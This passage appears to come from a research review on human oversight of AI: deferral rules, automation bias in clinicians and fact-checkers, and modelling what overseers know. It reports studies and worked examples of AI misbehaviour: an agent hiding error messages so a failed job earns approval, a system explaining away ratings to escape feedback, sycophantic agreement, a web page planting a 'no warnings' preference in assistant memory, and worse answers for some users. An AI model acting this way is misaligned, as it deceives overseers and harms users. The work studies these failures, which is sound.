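Five commercial AI systems read the chest X-rays, which came from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Deferral reduced false alarms for three of the systems but didn't improve the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on the test answers and let it defer in as many as ten separate ranges of scores, but there was still almost nothing to gain. The scores of those two systems were evidently a poor guide to when a radiologist would do better. A rule that also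 used the image or the radiologist's record might still have found some cases worth deferring.

All these tests used decisions that clinicians had made before CoDoC existed. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical", and the researchers called for studies that follow patients forward in time. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that used a similar approach to judge liver scarring from scans and reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent.

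A prospective trial in breast screening has since tested a simpler rule. The AI gave each of 31,301 women's exams a risk score from 1 to 10. As OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains, it cleared exams scored 1 to 7 by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every exam also went through ordinary double reading for comparison. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also called back 14.8 percent more women for further tests, too large an increase to meet the trial's standard.

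This is good evidence that an AI can take over many low-risk exams without reducing the number of cancers found. It doesn't show that deferral itself finds more cancers. The additional cancers must have been found in exams that radiologists read with the AI's help, because the AI declared all the other exams normal. The rule for deferring was a threshold on cancer risk, so it didn't depend on what the radiologists were good at.

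In a Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every exam. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either ordinary double reading or a system in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the exam. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what the readers had missed, met the trial's standard for being no higher with the AI.

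### People who know that an AI has deferred

The main objection to learning to defer is that it assumes a person's chance of being right stays the same when a machine refers a case to her. It typically estimates that chance from answers she gave on her own.

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people and the Serengeti photographs. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, and the researchers varied what they told people about each one. With no message, people were right 58.4 percent of the time. With a message saying that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that people realized the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they didn't test this explanation.

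Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. On photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent, about the same as guessing, under the other conditions. The AI's correct predictions helped less than its wrong ones hurt, because people already tended to agree with the correct ones. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and they don't expect the same pattern in every task.

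Announcing a deferral seems to have done harm in one medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in writing. The patients were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For roughly half the clinicians, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

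| Decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions was better than showing them, but clinicians still missed more of the needed treatments than they had without any AI. When the AI withheld its prediction about heart failure, they may have assumed the patient didn't have it, particularly if the AI had just predicted that pneumonia was likely, even though they had confirmed in writing before starting that a deferral didn't mean this. The Serengeti task had only one question per photograph, so no other prediction could distract people, which may be why the message helped there.

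The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later mistakes. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used such tools before showed hardly any increase in missed treatments, but they also differed from the other clinicians in age and training. On the other hand, Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system doesn't have those diagnoses, so it would show clinicians more misleading predictions.

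A change of this size can reverse a decision to defer. Suppose the pharmacist has a 75 percent chance of being right about the dose, but this falls by 11 points when she knows that the agent has deferred, as the clinicians' accuracy did for patients who needed treatment. The value of deferring is then 0.64 minus the 0.05 penalty for asking, or 0.59, and the agent would do slightly better to decide the case itself.

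People may also reject an AI's correct warnings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had pairs of readers settle disagreements between an AI and an earlier human reader. The pairs removed many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, most of whose tumors were found only later. Many of these decisions were understandable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumor's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. A simulation that assumed reviewers would accept correct warnings would not have shown these rejections.

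The obvious remedy is to train the rule on answers that people give when they receive deferred cases with the message they will see in practice. Shi and colleagues likewise call for learning-to-defer methods that account for how AI assistance changes people's performance. This training data is more expensive to collect because old records are no longer enough, and a hospital that changes the message may have to collect it again.

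### Errors made with confidence

The optimal rule compares true probabilities, but a real system has only estimates. If the agent is wrong about a dose but estimates a 98 percent chance that it is right, it will never ask the pharmacist. Even if it correctly estimated that she was always right about such doses, her score would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 after the penalty for asking, still below 0.98. A better directory entry for her can't fix this, because the mistake is in the agent's metaknowledge about itself.

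Training can produce this kind of overconfidence. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of Madras's method on photographs, the system learned never to defer. The classifier fit its training photographs almost perfectly, while the person's error rate stayed the same, so deferring offered no advantage by the measure used in training.

Learning to defer can correct some confident errors. If past records show that the agent is often wrong about a certain kind of case and the pharmacist is often right, training can teach the agent to defer those cases, even when it would otherwise have been confident. But the records must include such errors, and the new case must have some feature that identifies it as the same kind. Records from before the laboratory changed its units in March would not help, because they would show the dosing calculator working properly.

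A confidence threshold can leave many of an AI's errors unreviewed. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate, and the 280 on which its confidence was below a threshold went to people. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in those 280 sentences. The other 125 or so, more than half, were above the threshold, so no person would have reviewed them.

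Random referral would send some of the remaining 1,638 sentences to people regardless of the system's confidence. Its great advantage is that high confidence can't exempt a sentence from review, provided that someone other than the system draws the sample. The reviews also measure the error rate on the cases the system keeps and supply examples of confident errors for training a better rule.

Checking a random sample is a poor way to catch the errors themselves. If people checked a random 5 percent of those sentences, or 82, they would see about 6 of the 125 errors and miss the other 119 or so.

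Reviewers might not recognize even those 6. The same figures imply that the AI was right about 92 percent of the time on the sentences above the threshold, and the majority vote of unassisted people about 82 percent. Random referral would make the results worse if the people's verdict replaced the AI's. Most disagreements would come from the people's mistakes, so an audit would need more careful checkers or more time per sentence.

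## How can an AI system model what its overseer knows?

The deferral rules described so far need an estimate of how likely the overseer is to be right. An AI system can estimate this fairly well from a record of the overseer's answers that somebody has checked, but much less reliably from the way she writes. Working out what she believes the AI has done is harder still, and the main work on it is theoretical. Modeling the overseer can also do harm, because AI systems sometimes leave out important information or agree too readily because of what they assume about a person.

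A system might try to estimate how skilled the overseer is in each topic, what she has seen of the current case, and what she believes the AI is doing. An overseer can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. A pharmacist who is excellent at doses may still approve a bad one because this morning's blood test never appeared on her screen. She may also approve a bad dose after seeing everything, because she wrongly believes that the AI dose calculator converts the laboratory's units.

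What she has seen is the easiest of these to record, since software can log whatever it displays. But the log won't include a phone call from the ward, and it can show that a page was open but not that she read it. If the blood test matters, it is safer for the agent to show the result again next to the question.

### A record of checked answers

Suppose the pharmacist got eight of ten chemistry questions right and three of ten pharmacy law questions right. The simplest estimates of her skill are 80 and 30 percent. But this method is unreliable with few answers, because someone who has answered only one question, and got it right, would have an estimated skill of 100 percent.

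A Bayesian record avoids this by starting with a prior, a statement of what the system assumes before it has any answers. A uniform prior treats every level of accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *k* right answers out of *n*, the estimate is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

as if she had also given one right answer and one wrong one before the record began. That gives 9/12, or 0.75, for chemistry and 4/12, or 0.33, for law.

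By the same calculation, her accuracy in chemistry has a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.48 and 0.94, and her accuracy in law has a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.11 and 0.61. Twenty answers are enough to say that she is better at chemistry (the chance is about 98.5 percent), but not to settle a close decision about whether to defer to her. For example, if the agent has a 70 percent chance of being right about a chemistry question, her accuracy could easily be higher or lower than that.

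The record's accuracy depends on how the answers are graded, how the questions are labeled, and which questions the pharmacist gets. The agent can't grade the answers alone, because it would mark her wrong every time she correctly disagreed with it. The topic labels also need to be a sensible size. A label as broad as "chemistry" may hide that she is very good at drug interactions and poor at unit conversions, but if every drug has its own label, most labels will have no answers. If the agent sends her only the hardest chemistry questions, the record will underestimate how well she does on ordinary ones.

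Old answers should also count for less, since people learn and forget. One way to do this is to halve the weight of each answer every year. After a year without new questions, her eight right and two wrong answers in chemistry would count as four and one, and the estimate would fall from 0.75 to about 0.71 and become less certain.

Designers of computer tutors have worked on a similar problem for decades. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, the tutor estimates the chance that a student has learned a skill, allowing for guesses and slips. Suppose this chance is 50 percent, students who have the skill answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and the others guess correctly 20 percent of the time. A right answer raises the chance to 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent. If students have a 10 percent chance of learning the skill from each exercise,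 the estimate then rises to 84 percent. Later versions allow for forgetting, or use neural networks to learn how skills are related.

Allowing for guesses matters a great deal for overseers, because someone who approves everything will be right about all the good work. Suppose people who can read code approve 95 percent of good programs and wrongly object to the rest, while people who can't read it approve every program. The pharmacist has approved 20 programs, all of them good. By the simple record, her accuracy would be 21/22, or 95 percent. But if the agent began with a 50 percent chance that she can read code, her 20 approvals should lower it to about 26 percent, because someone who can read code would probably have objected to something by now. Under the same assumptions, if she found a single fault by herself, that would show she can read code.

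### Guessing expertise from a conversation

A new overseer has no track record, so a system might try to judge her expertise from what she writes. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, found that language models could hardly do this from a single user question. The models chose among five levels, from novice to expert, and were right 16 to 22 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

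Cao and Huang's test made success nearly impossible. They took their questions from exam collections and then assigned a level of expertise to the imagined person asking, so the wording probably contained almost no information about that level. When they simply asked GPT-4o to judge the level, it answered "unknown" for 83 percent of the questions from one collection, which seems reasonable.

Their more useful result is that asking the user questions helps. They built a system that asks the user a short question before it answers, such as one about how she reasons about the subject. With an average of 1.2 such questions, it identified the level of human participants 56 to 77 percent of the time. However, each participant was playing someone with an assigned level and a list of the concepts a person at that level should know, and real people's knowledge is patchier.

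In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students researched tasks in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot, and rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 for each of the 1,270 questions they typed. A language model then estimated these ratings from the questions' text and from typing patterns such as speed, pauses and corrections. Its estimates were off by 0.40 points on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method.

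That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because about half the questions came from self-described novices. Based on the published counts, a program that always answered "novice" would have been off by only 0.95. The new method still clearly beats that. Most of its advantage came from the text rather than the typing, since the text alone gave an error of 0.49. For each estimate, the model had ten earlier questions from the same student, with the student's own ratings. It did worse with examples from other people, so it would be less useful with an overseer it had never met.

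Typing patterns corrected some of the model's mistakes about users' expertise. One computer science student, a self-rated expert, asked the chatbot to explain everything about two scheduling methods. From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's question, but the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. Park and colleagues warn that typing also varies with tiredness, the keyboard and motor impairments, and that recording it raises privacy concerns.

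Neither experiment shows that a model can tell whether an overseer will be right, because Cao and Huang's participants were assigned expertise levels and Park and colleagues' students rated themselves. A confident, fluent pharmacist might look like an expert in both kinds of test and still miss the units error. A system can reasonably use inferred expertise as the starting point for an overseer's record, but checked answers should soon outweigh it.

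### What the overseer believes the AI did

Estimates of people's skills help a system decide whom to ask, and estimates of their beliefs help it interpret their answers. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, which reflect what the raters think happened. In one early case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People rating it on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval trained the system to put the hand there instead.

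Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating a person's rating of an AI system's behavior as a rating of what she believed she saw. If the system knows that she thought a robot hand was holding a ball, it can learn from her approval that she wants the ball held.

Their theory describes each run of an AI system by its features, such as whether the job worked. The person places some value, R, on each feature. The true value of a run is the sum over all features of

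(how much of the feature is present) × R,

while her rating is the sum of

(how much of the feature she *believes* is present) × R.

A human belief model consists of a list of features, a rule for how much of each feature is actually present, a rule for how much the overseer believes is present, and any limits on what her values could be. The system is given this model and her ratings, and tries to work out R.

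Suppose an agent imports laboratory results overnight, and its overseer reads the log in the morning. She values a working import at 10 and a hidden error at −5, but the agent doesn't know these numbers. In the table, 1 means a feature is present and 0 means it is absent.

| Run | Import worked: true / believed | Error hidden: true / believed | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Import works, clean log | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 10 |
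| B. Import fails, log shows the error | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Import fails with error messages off, clean log | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 10 | −5 |

In run C, the overseer sees a clean log and infers that the import worked. Ordinary reward learning matches her ratings to what really happened. It learns from run A that a working import is worth 10, and from run C that a hidden error is also worth 10. An agent trained on these values has as much reason to switch off the error messages as to make the import work.

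With a correct belief model, the system attributes her rating of run C to the success she thought she saw. Runs A and C then both show that a working import is worth 10. The system no longer learns that hiding errors is good, but it doesn't learn that hiding them is bad either, because any value for a hidden error from −1,000 to 1,000 fits her ratings equally well. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the differences in true value that the ratings leave open, and more clean logs wouldn't reduce it here.

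Suppose the import fails in run D with the error messages off, but this time the overseer notices and gives a rating of −5. From this one run, the system can work out that a hidden error is worth −5, and that run C was worth −5 too, even though she gave it a 10. She only needs to notice one hidden error, as long as the system knows which ones she missed.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears, meaning that any change to R that leaves all her ratings the same also leaves the true value of every possible run the same. One way to guarantee this is to have ratings of enough different cases that a weighted sum of her beliefs about them can reproduce the true features of any run. Knowledge about her values can also make up for missing ratings. If the system already knew that she minds a hidden error half as much as she likes a working import, run A alone would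 be enough.

This result implies that the pharmacist's code reviews can't reveal how much she would mind a particular fault, however many she gives, because she can't read code and so never believes the fault is present. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator misses a security hole and the ratings leave open whether security holes are desirable. The hospital could instead ask the pharmacist to rate simulated runs described in plain language, which she could do easily. One run could show the calculator misreading the units and recommending a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

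Getting the belief model is the larger problem, since nobody can list everything a person notices and cares about. Lang and Forré show that the system can instead use a broader, "covering" model that can represent every combination of true values and ratings the real one allows. If the covering model is complete, it leads to the same answer as the real one.

One proposal is to build a model of the overseer's knowledge from the internal activity of a large AI model, where researchers have found many human concepts in an easily readable form. One copy of the AI model would process the full run. Another would process what the overseer saw, with an instruction to think about it as a typical human evaluator would. This second model could instead be an earlier, less capable version that might share the overseer's blind spots. The proposal is presented as preliminary, without experiments, and it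 isn't clear that telling a model to think like a person changes its internal activity in the right way.

Errors in the belief model could also be dangerous. Suppose the overseer knew that the import in run C had failed, but gave the run a 10 because it was only a rehearsal. A system that assumed she had trusted the clean log would draw the wrong lesson from her rating. In principle, it could explain away any inconvenient rating by supposing she had misunderstood, and then her feedback would no longer control the system. A simple safeguard is to test the belief model directly by asking her whether she thinks the import worked before she rates the run.

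### Worse answers for some people

Wegner's couples fell back on stereotypes when they knew little about a partner, and language models seem to have similar defaults. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for these defaults inside Llama 2, an openly available chat model. They trained simple classifiers to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's internal activity during a conversation. They then altered that activity to match a different kind of user and checked whether the answers changed.

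The answers did change, sometimes for the worse. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights, even though the available flights don't depend on who is asking.

A model's assumptions about a user's education can also affect its accuracy. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions along with a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer nearly 11 percent of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography.

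Those models are old, and the biographies were close to caricature, but newer models also react to descriptions of the user. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five newer models with saved notes saying that the user was anxious and not good with numbers. In three of them, these notes raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with irrelevant notes. The way users write can also affect the answers they get. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, compared the responses of 34 open-weight models to more and less fluent versions of the same kinds of writing request, and the least fluent versions got noticeably worse responses. *MIRA* (2026) found that medical answers contained less of the key information when there were signs of low health literacy.

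Some of these gaps depend on who measures them. *IatroBench* (2026) compared medical answers given to laypeople and physicians. When Claude Opus graded its own answers, laypeople seemed to get much worse ones, with a gap of 0.65 points on the benchmark's scale of harmful omissions. An independent judge put the gap at 0.06.

An AI system can also tell people less when it takes them for experts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models about giving up smoking, and five of them gave fewer of the basic facts to people who described themselves as experts than to novices. The self-described experts also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices, so expertise may not be the whole reason. This pattern could hurt an overseer if, for example, an agent left out a basic detail such as the units of a blood test because it was reporting to a senior pharmacist.

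### Preferences that remove warnings

Meske and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI assistants soon forgot what they knew. Assistants that remember may instead leave out information the user needs. Cahyono tested this with 100 questions about everyday decisions, each with at least two pieces of information that the user needed, and varied only the assistant's memory of the user. When that memory held one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, the share of answers missing a critical item rose from 16 to 64 percent for the worst model and from 4 to 12 percent for the best. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

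An AI system can mistake text from another source for its user's preference. When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, two of the five models always saved it to memory as the user's own wish. Later, someone with an attached garage asked one of these models where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Its entire answer was "Under an eave or awning", with no mention of carbon monoxide. Two other models almost never saved the line, and their answers didn't change.

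Cahyono used inexpensive models and didn't show that the missing information led to worse decisions. When another AI model played the user, the planted preference made little difference to how often its plans were harmful or uninformed. This is probably because the model already had the information the answers left out, which a pharmacist reading about code wouldn't have.

The most useful part of the study is a partial remedy in which the assistant first listed what the user needed to know, using the question and the facts of the case but not its notes on her personality and preferences. It then wrote a simplified answer that had to include those points. For one model, this cut the share of answers with a critical gap from 47 to 19 percent, while an instruction not to omit anything important cut it only to 31 percent. An agent could likewise decide what its overseer must see before consulting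 its model of her, and use that model only to decide how to explain the information.

### Flattery and the wish to satisfy

An accurate record of an overseer's skill can still lead an AI to agree with her too much. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave models exam questions and an answer that someone had endorsed. In one set of medical results, a board-certified physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 38 percentage points when the answer was correct and lowered it by 36 when the answer was wrong. A first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

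Giving experts more weight is sensible, since they are usually right. But an agent that adopts a pharmacist's wrong dose can't warn her about it, so it should record its own answer before seeing hers.

Agreement may do more damage when the overseer knows little. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) argues that flattery is especially harmful to novices, who can't easily check what they are told. Some indirect evidence suggests that tailoring answers to a person can also mislead. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), larger models taught facts to small models that stood in for human users. The small models' factual accuracy was 10.5 percent lower on average when the larger models personalized their answers. Small models may not learn as people do, so the effect still needs to be tested on people.

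People may not object to being misled in this way, because a pleasant answer can feel the same as a correct one. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that users had worse experiences when it answered below their level of expertise. The students in Park and colleagues' study also preferred answers adapted to their level. Neither result shows that people understood more or caught more mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't judge an agent's model of the pharmacist by how satisfied she is.

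If an AI system is rewarded for satisfying an evaluator, training favors whatever she believes is good. Her belief is usually correct, but where she can't tell good work from bad, training pushes the system toward satisfying her instead of being right. Lang and Forré point out that this pressure grows as AI systems do more that people can't fully evaluate. A record of what she knows would then also show the system which mistakes she would miss.

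That is a reason to keep the pharmacist's scores separate from the AI agent whose work she judges. A hospital could store them in the software that routes cases, and that software would send code to the database engineer without telling the agent why. The agent would lose some ability to tailor its explanations, but it could still ask the pharmacist what she needs explained. Other people could check its finished work against what happened.

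### Should overseers see and correct the record?

An overseer who can see what a system assumes about her can catch some of these mistakes. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users a chatbot's guesses about them and let them change those guesses. In a test with 19 people, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average after six exchanges. Over whole conversations, they were right more often for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent).

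Changing the settings exposed assumptions that users would otherwise have missed. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his social class to low. Some found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot assumed about them, but one said that if such a model of the user existed, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the study tested their reactions but did not test whether corrections made the answers more accurate.

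An overseer has a strong case for access to the system's record about her, because the record determines which cases she sees and she may be legally responsible for the results. She can also correct the record with facts that the system lacks. If it assumes that pharmacists can't program, for example, a pharmacist who spent ten years as a software developer can tell it otherwise in a sentence. Cahyono recommends that AI memory show where each belief about a user came from, which would also let the overseer spot a recorded preference that she never expressed.

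The main objection to letting people set their own expertise scores is that they misjudge themselves, as Fügener and colleagues' participants did with the hardest photographs. Some students in Park and colleagues' study revised their view of their own expertise within a single session, as they learned more or ran into something unfamiliar. If the pharmacist could set her own score, she might raise it in law, where she has been wrong seven times out of ten, or lower it in chemistry to get fewer cases.

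The objection applies to some entries more than others. She is the best source on her training, what she has read and how she likes things explained, so she should be able to change those entries directly. Her accuracy, though, should be measured by testing. If she thinks her score in law is unfair, she could challenge the marking of particular answers or ask for new questions.

The system can still use her own opinion as a starting estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose she believes that she is right about law 80 percent of the time, and the system gives this belief the weight of two answers, the same weight as the uniform prior. Its estimate is 0.80 before she has answered any questions. After she gets three out of ten right, the estimate is (1.6 + 3)/12, or 0.38, compared with 0.33 if the system had started from the uniform prior instead.

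## Do deferral and assistance improve the checking of AI outputs?

Deferral and assistance sometimes improve the checking of AI outputs, though usually by only a point or two. In a large fact-checking study, people and an AI checker were more accurate together than either was alone, because the AI left the sentences it was least sure of to people. A later study of a wider range of safety-related tasks did not find this gain consistently. It also found that people caught fewer of an AI's mistakes when they had assistance, meaning information the AI gives overseers to make up for what they lack. Much of the difference seems to come from what the assistance contained. People who see an AI's answer tend to adopt it even when it is wrong, and showing them only the evidence behind it seems to reduce this.

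### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences that the chatbot Bard (now Gemini) wrote for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to use a search engine. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, for example, it might quote the daily adult requirement of 40 milligrams from one page and the 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of strawberries from another. It repeated this process 50 times for every sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and its confidence was the share of usable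 runs that gave that verdict.

The AI checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. The 475 people in the first wave of the study could search the web themselves, and their individual judgments were correct 75.1 percent of the time. Five or six of them judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was correct 80.6 percent of the time.

Jain and colleagues then replaced the AI's verdict with the people's majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On these sentences, the AI's accuracy was 60.5 percent and the people's was 71.3 percent. The replacement raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly.

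Another group later judged the 280 low-confidence sentences with the AI's search results and selected quotes. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5 percent of them, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Even perfect judgment on these sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 percent, because about 125 of the AI's errors were on sentences that people weren't asked to judge.

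### Help that misled people

The people who reached 91.3 percent saw the AI's evidence but not its conclusions. To find out which parts of its output were useful, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at the same time, each with a separate group averaging 72 people. One group had no help. The others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, along with a warning that any of it could be misleading.

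The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last figure is an estimate from the study's other results.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly canceled out, leaving overall accuracy at 69.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for people with no help. People who saw only search results and quotes reached 73.3 percent. They had no verdict to copy, so they presumably had to work out what the quotes showed. A quote can also be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

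Suppose the pharmacist's agent finds the laboratory's notice about new units and wrongly concludes that it doesn't affect the dosing calculator. She may see the mistake at once if the agent shows her the notice, but she may never read it if the agent just tells her that no changes are needed and that it is 90 percent sure.

A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy on the AI's errors too, but that drop could be due to chance. Because the experiments were small, this does not show that a verdict alone is safe.

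Raw search results neither helped nor harmed people, and took longer to read than any other form of assistance. So the AI seems to have been useful because it picked out the relevant quotes. Showing people a debate, with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, also made no reliable difference. But this was a weak test of debate as a method of oversight, because people had twice as much to read and nobody had trained the model to argue for an assigned side.

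People still relied too much on the AI in a further test that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their answers right. People without AI help did better than before on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1 percent, against 61.4 percent). But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those without help, so laziness probably doesn't fully explain the over-reliance.

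### How much of the gain was practice?

The 91.3 percent figure may be too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold by trying many thresholds on the same sentences they used to report the result, so part of the gain could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74 percent beat the AI alone. In a third wave of the study, which collected new judgments and used the same threshold, deferral to unassisted people again beat the AI, by 90.3 to 87.7 percent. But those people judged the same sentences, so the threshold still needs to be tested on new ones.

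The step from 89.3 to 91.3 percent is harder to attribute to the evidence. Anyone from the earlier experiments could join the group that produced the higher figure, so some of its members had practiced. Practice clearly mattered by the third wave, when unassisted individuals were right about 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent. (The improvement in majority verdicts is less clear. The third-wave figure was 85.8 percent, but the paper gives the first-wave figure as 80.6 percent in one place and 84.7 percent in another.)

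| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences in the third wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People with no help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| People with everything, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Practiced people therefore gained almost nothing from the evidence, with a gain of about four sentences in 1,918. The fullest assistance lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent (p = .004). They may have become so good at finding evidence that the AI's quotes helped them little, while its verdicts could still lead them to abandon correct answers.

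For less practiced people, the best test is the set of ten simultaneous experiments, where quoted evidence raised accuracy by 6 points (p = .023). However, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be 19 percent. The over-reliance caused by reasoning and verdicts had p-values below .001, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even after allowing for nine comparisons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance than that quotes improve accuracy.

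### Other tests of showing evidence

Two other experiments give some support for showing people evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check details that an AI had taken from science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers planted errors so that about 30 percent of the answers were wrong, and randomly assigned each person to see the full article, three passages from it, or an AI's explanation of the answer.

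People with the three passages were about as accurate as people with the full article, and faster. People with explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong answers. The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the planted errors. Still, a model may well generate similar justifications for its own mistakes. The passages came from a simple keyword-matching program, which can't generate justifications. But passages can leave out something important, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for complicated answers.

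Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, people could accept the verdict or decide that it needed more research, and they could open the documents the AI had used. They rated these documents the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the AI also gave an explanation, so a fluent summary can draw attention away from the evidence. Because everyone saw the AI's verdict, the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have prevented mistakes.

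### Assistance that hid the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested deferral and assistance on a much wider range of work, with 416 people and 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Panels of three unassisted people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3 percent. Choosing perfectly between the panel and the model on each question would have given 78.0 percent, the oracle bound.

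The researchers tried two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, broke the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Accuracy of panels of three | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
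| Candidate answers, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less useful as a check on the AI. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. The unassisted panels answered roughly 500 of these correctly, while the assisted panels, which saw candidate answers on the screen, answered roughly 280 correctly. The assisted panels did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, but this added little because Sonnet's answer was already available. Perfect choices between the panel's answer and Sonnet's would have given about 72 percent accuracy with the assisted panels, compared with 78 percent with the unassisted panels.

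Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing several candidates would help people notice when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong, but it seldom did. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was correct, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11 percent of the time in the deception dataset and 16 percent in the dataset about users' preferences. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have written more persuasive arguments for that candidate, or people may have been prone to the same mistakes.

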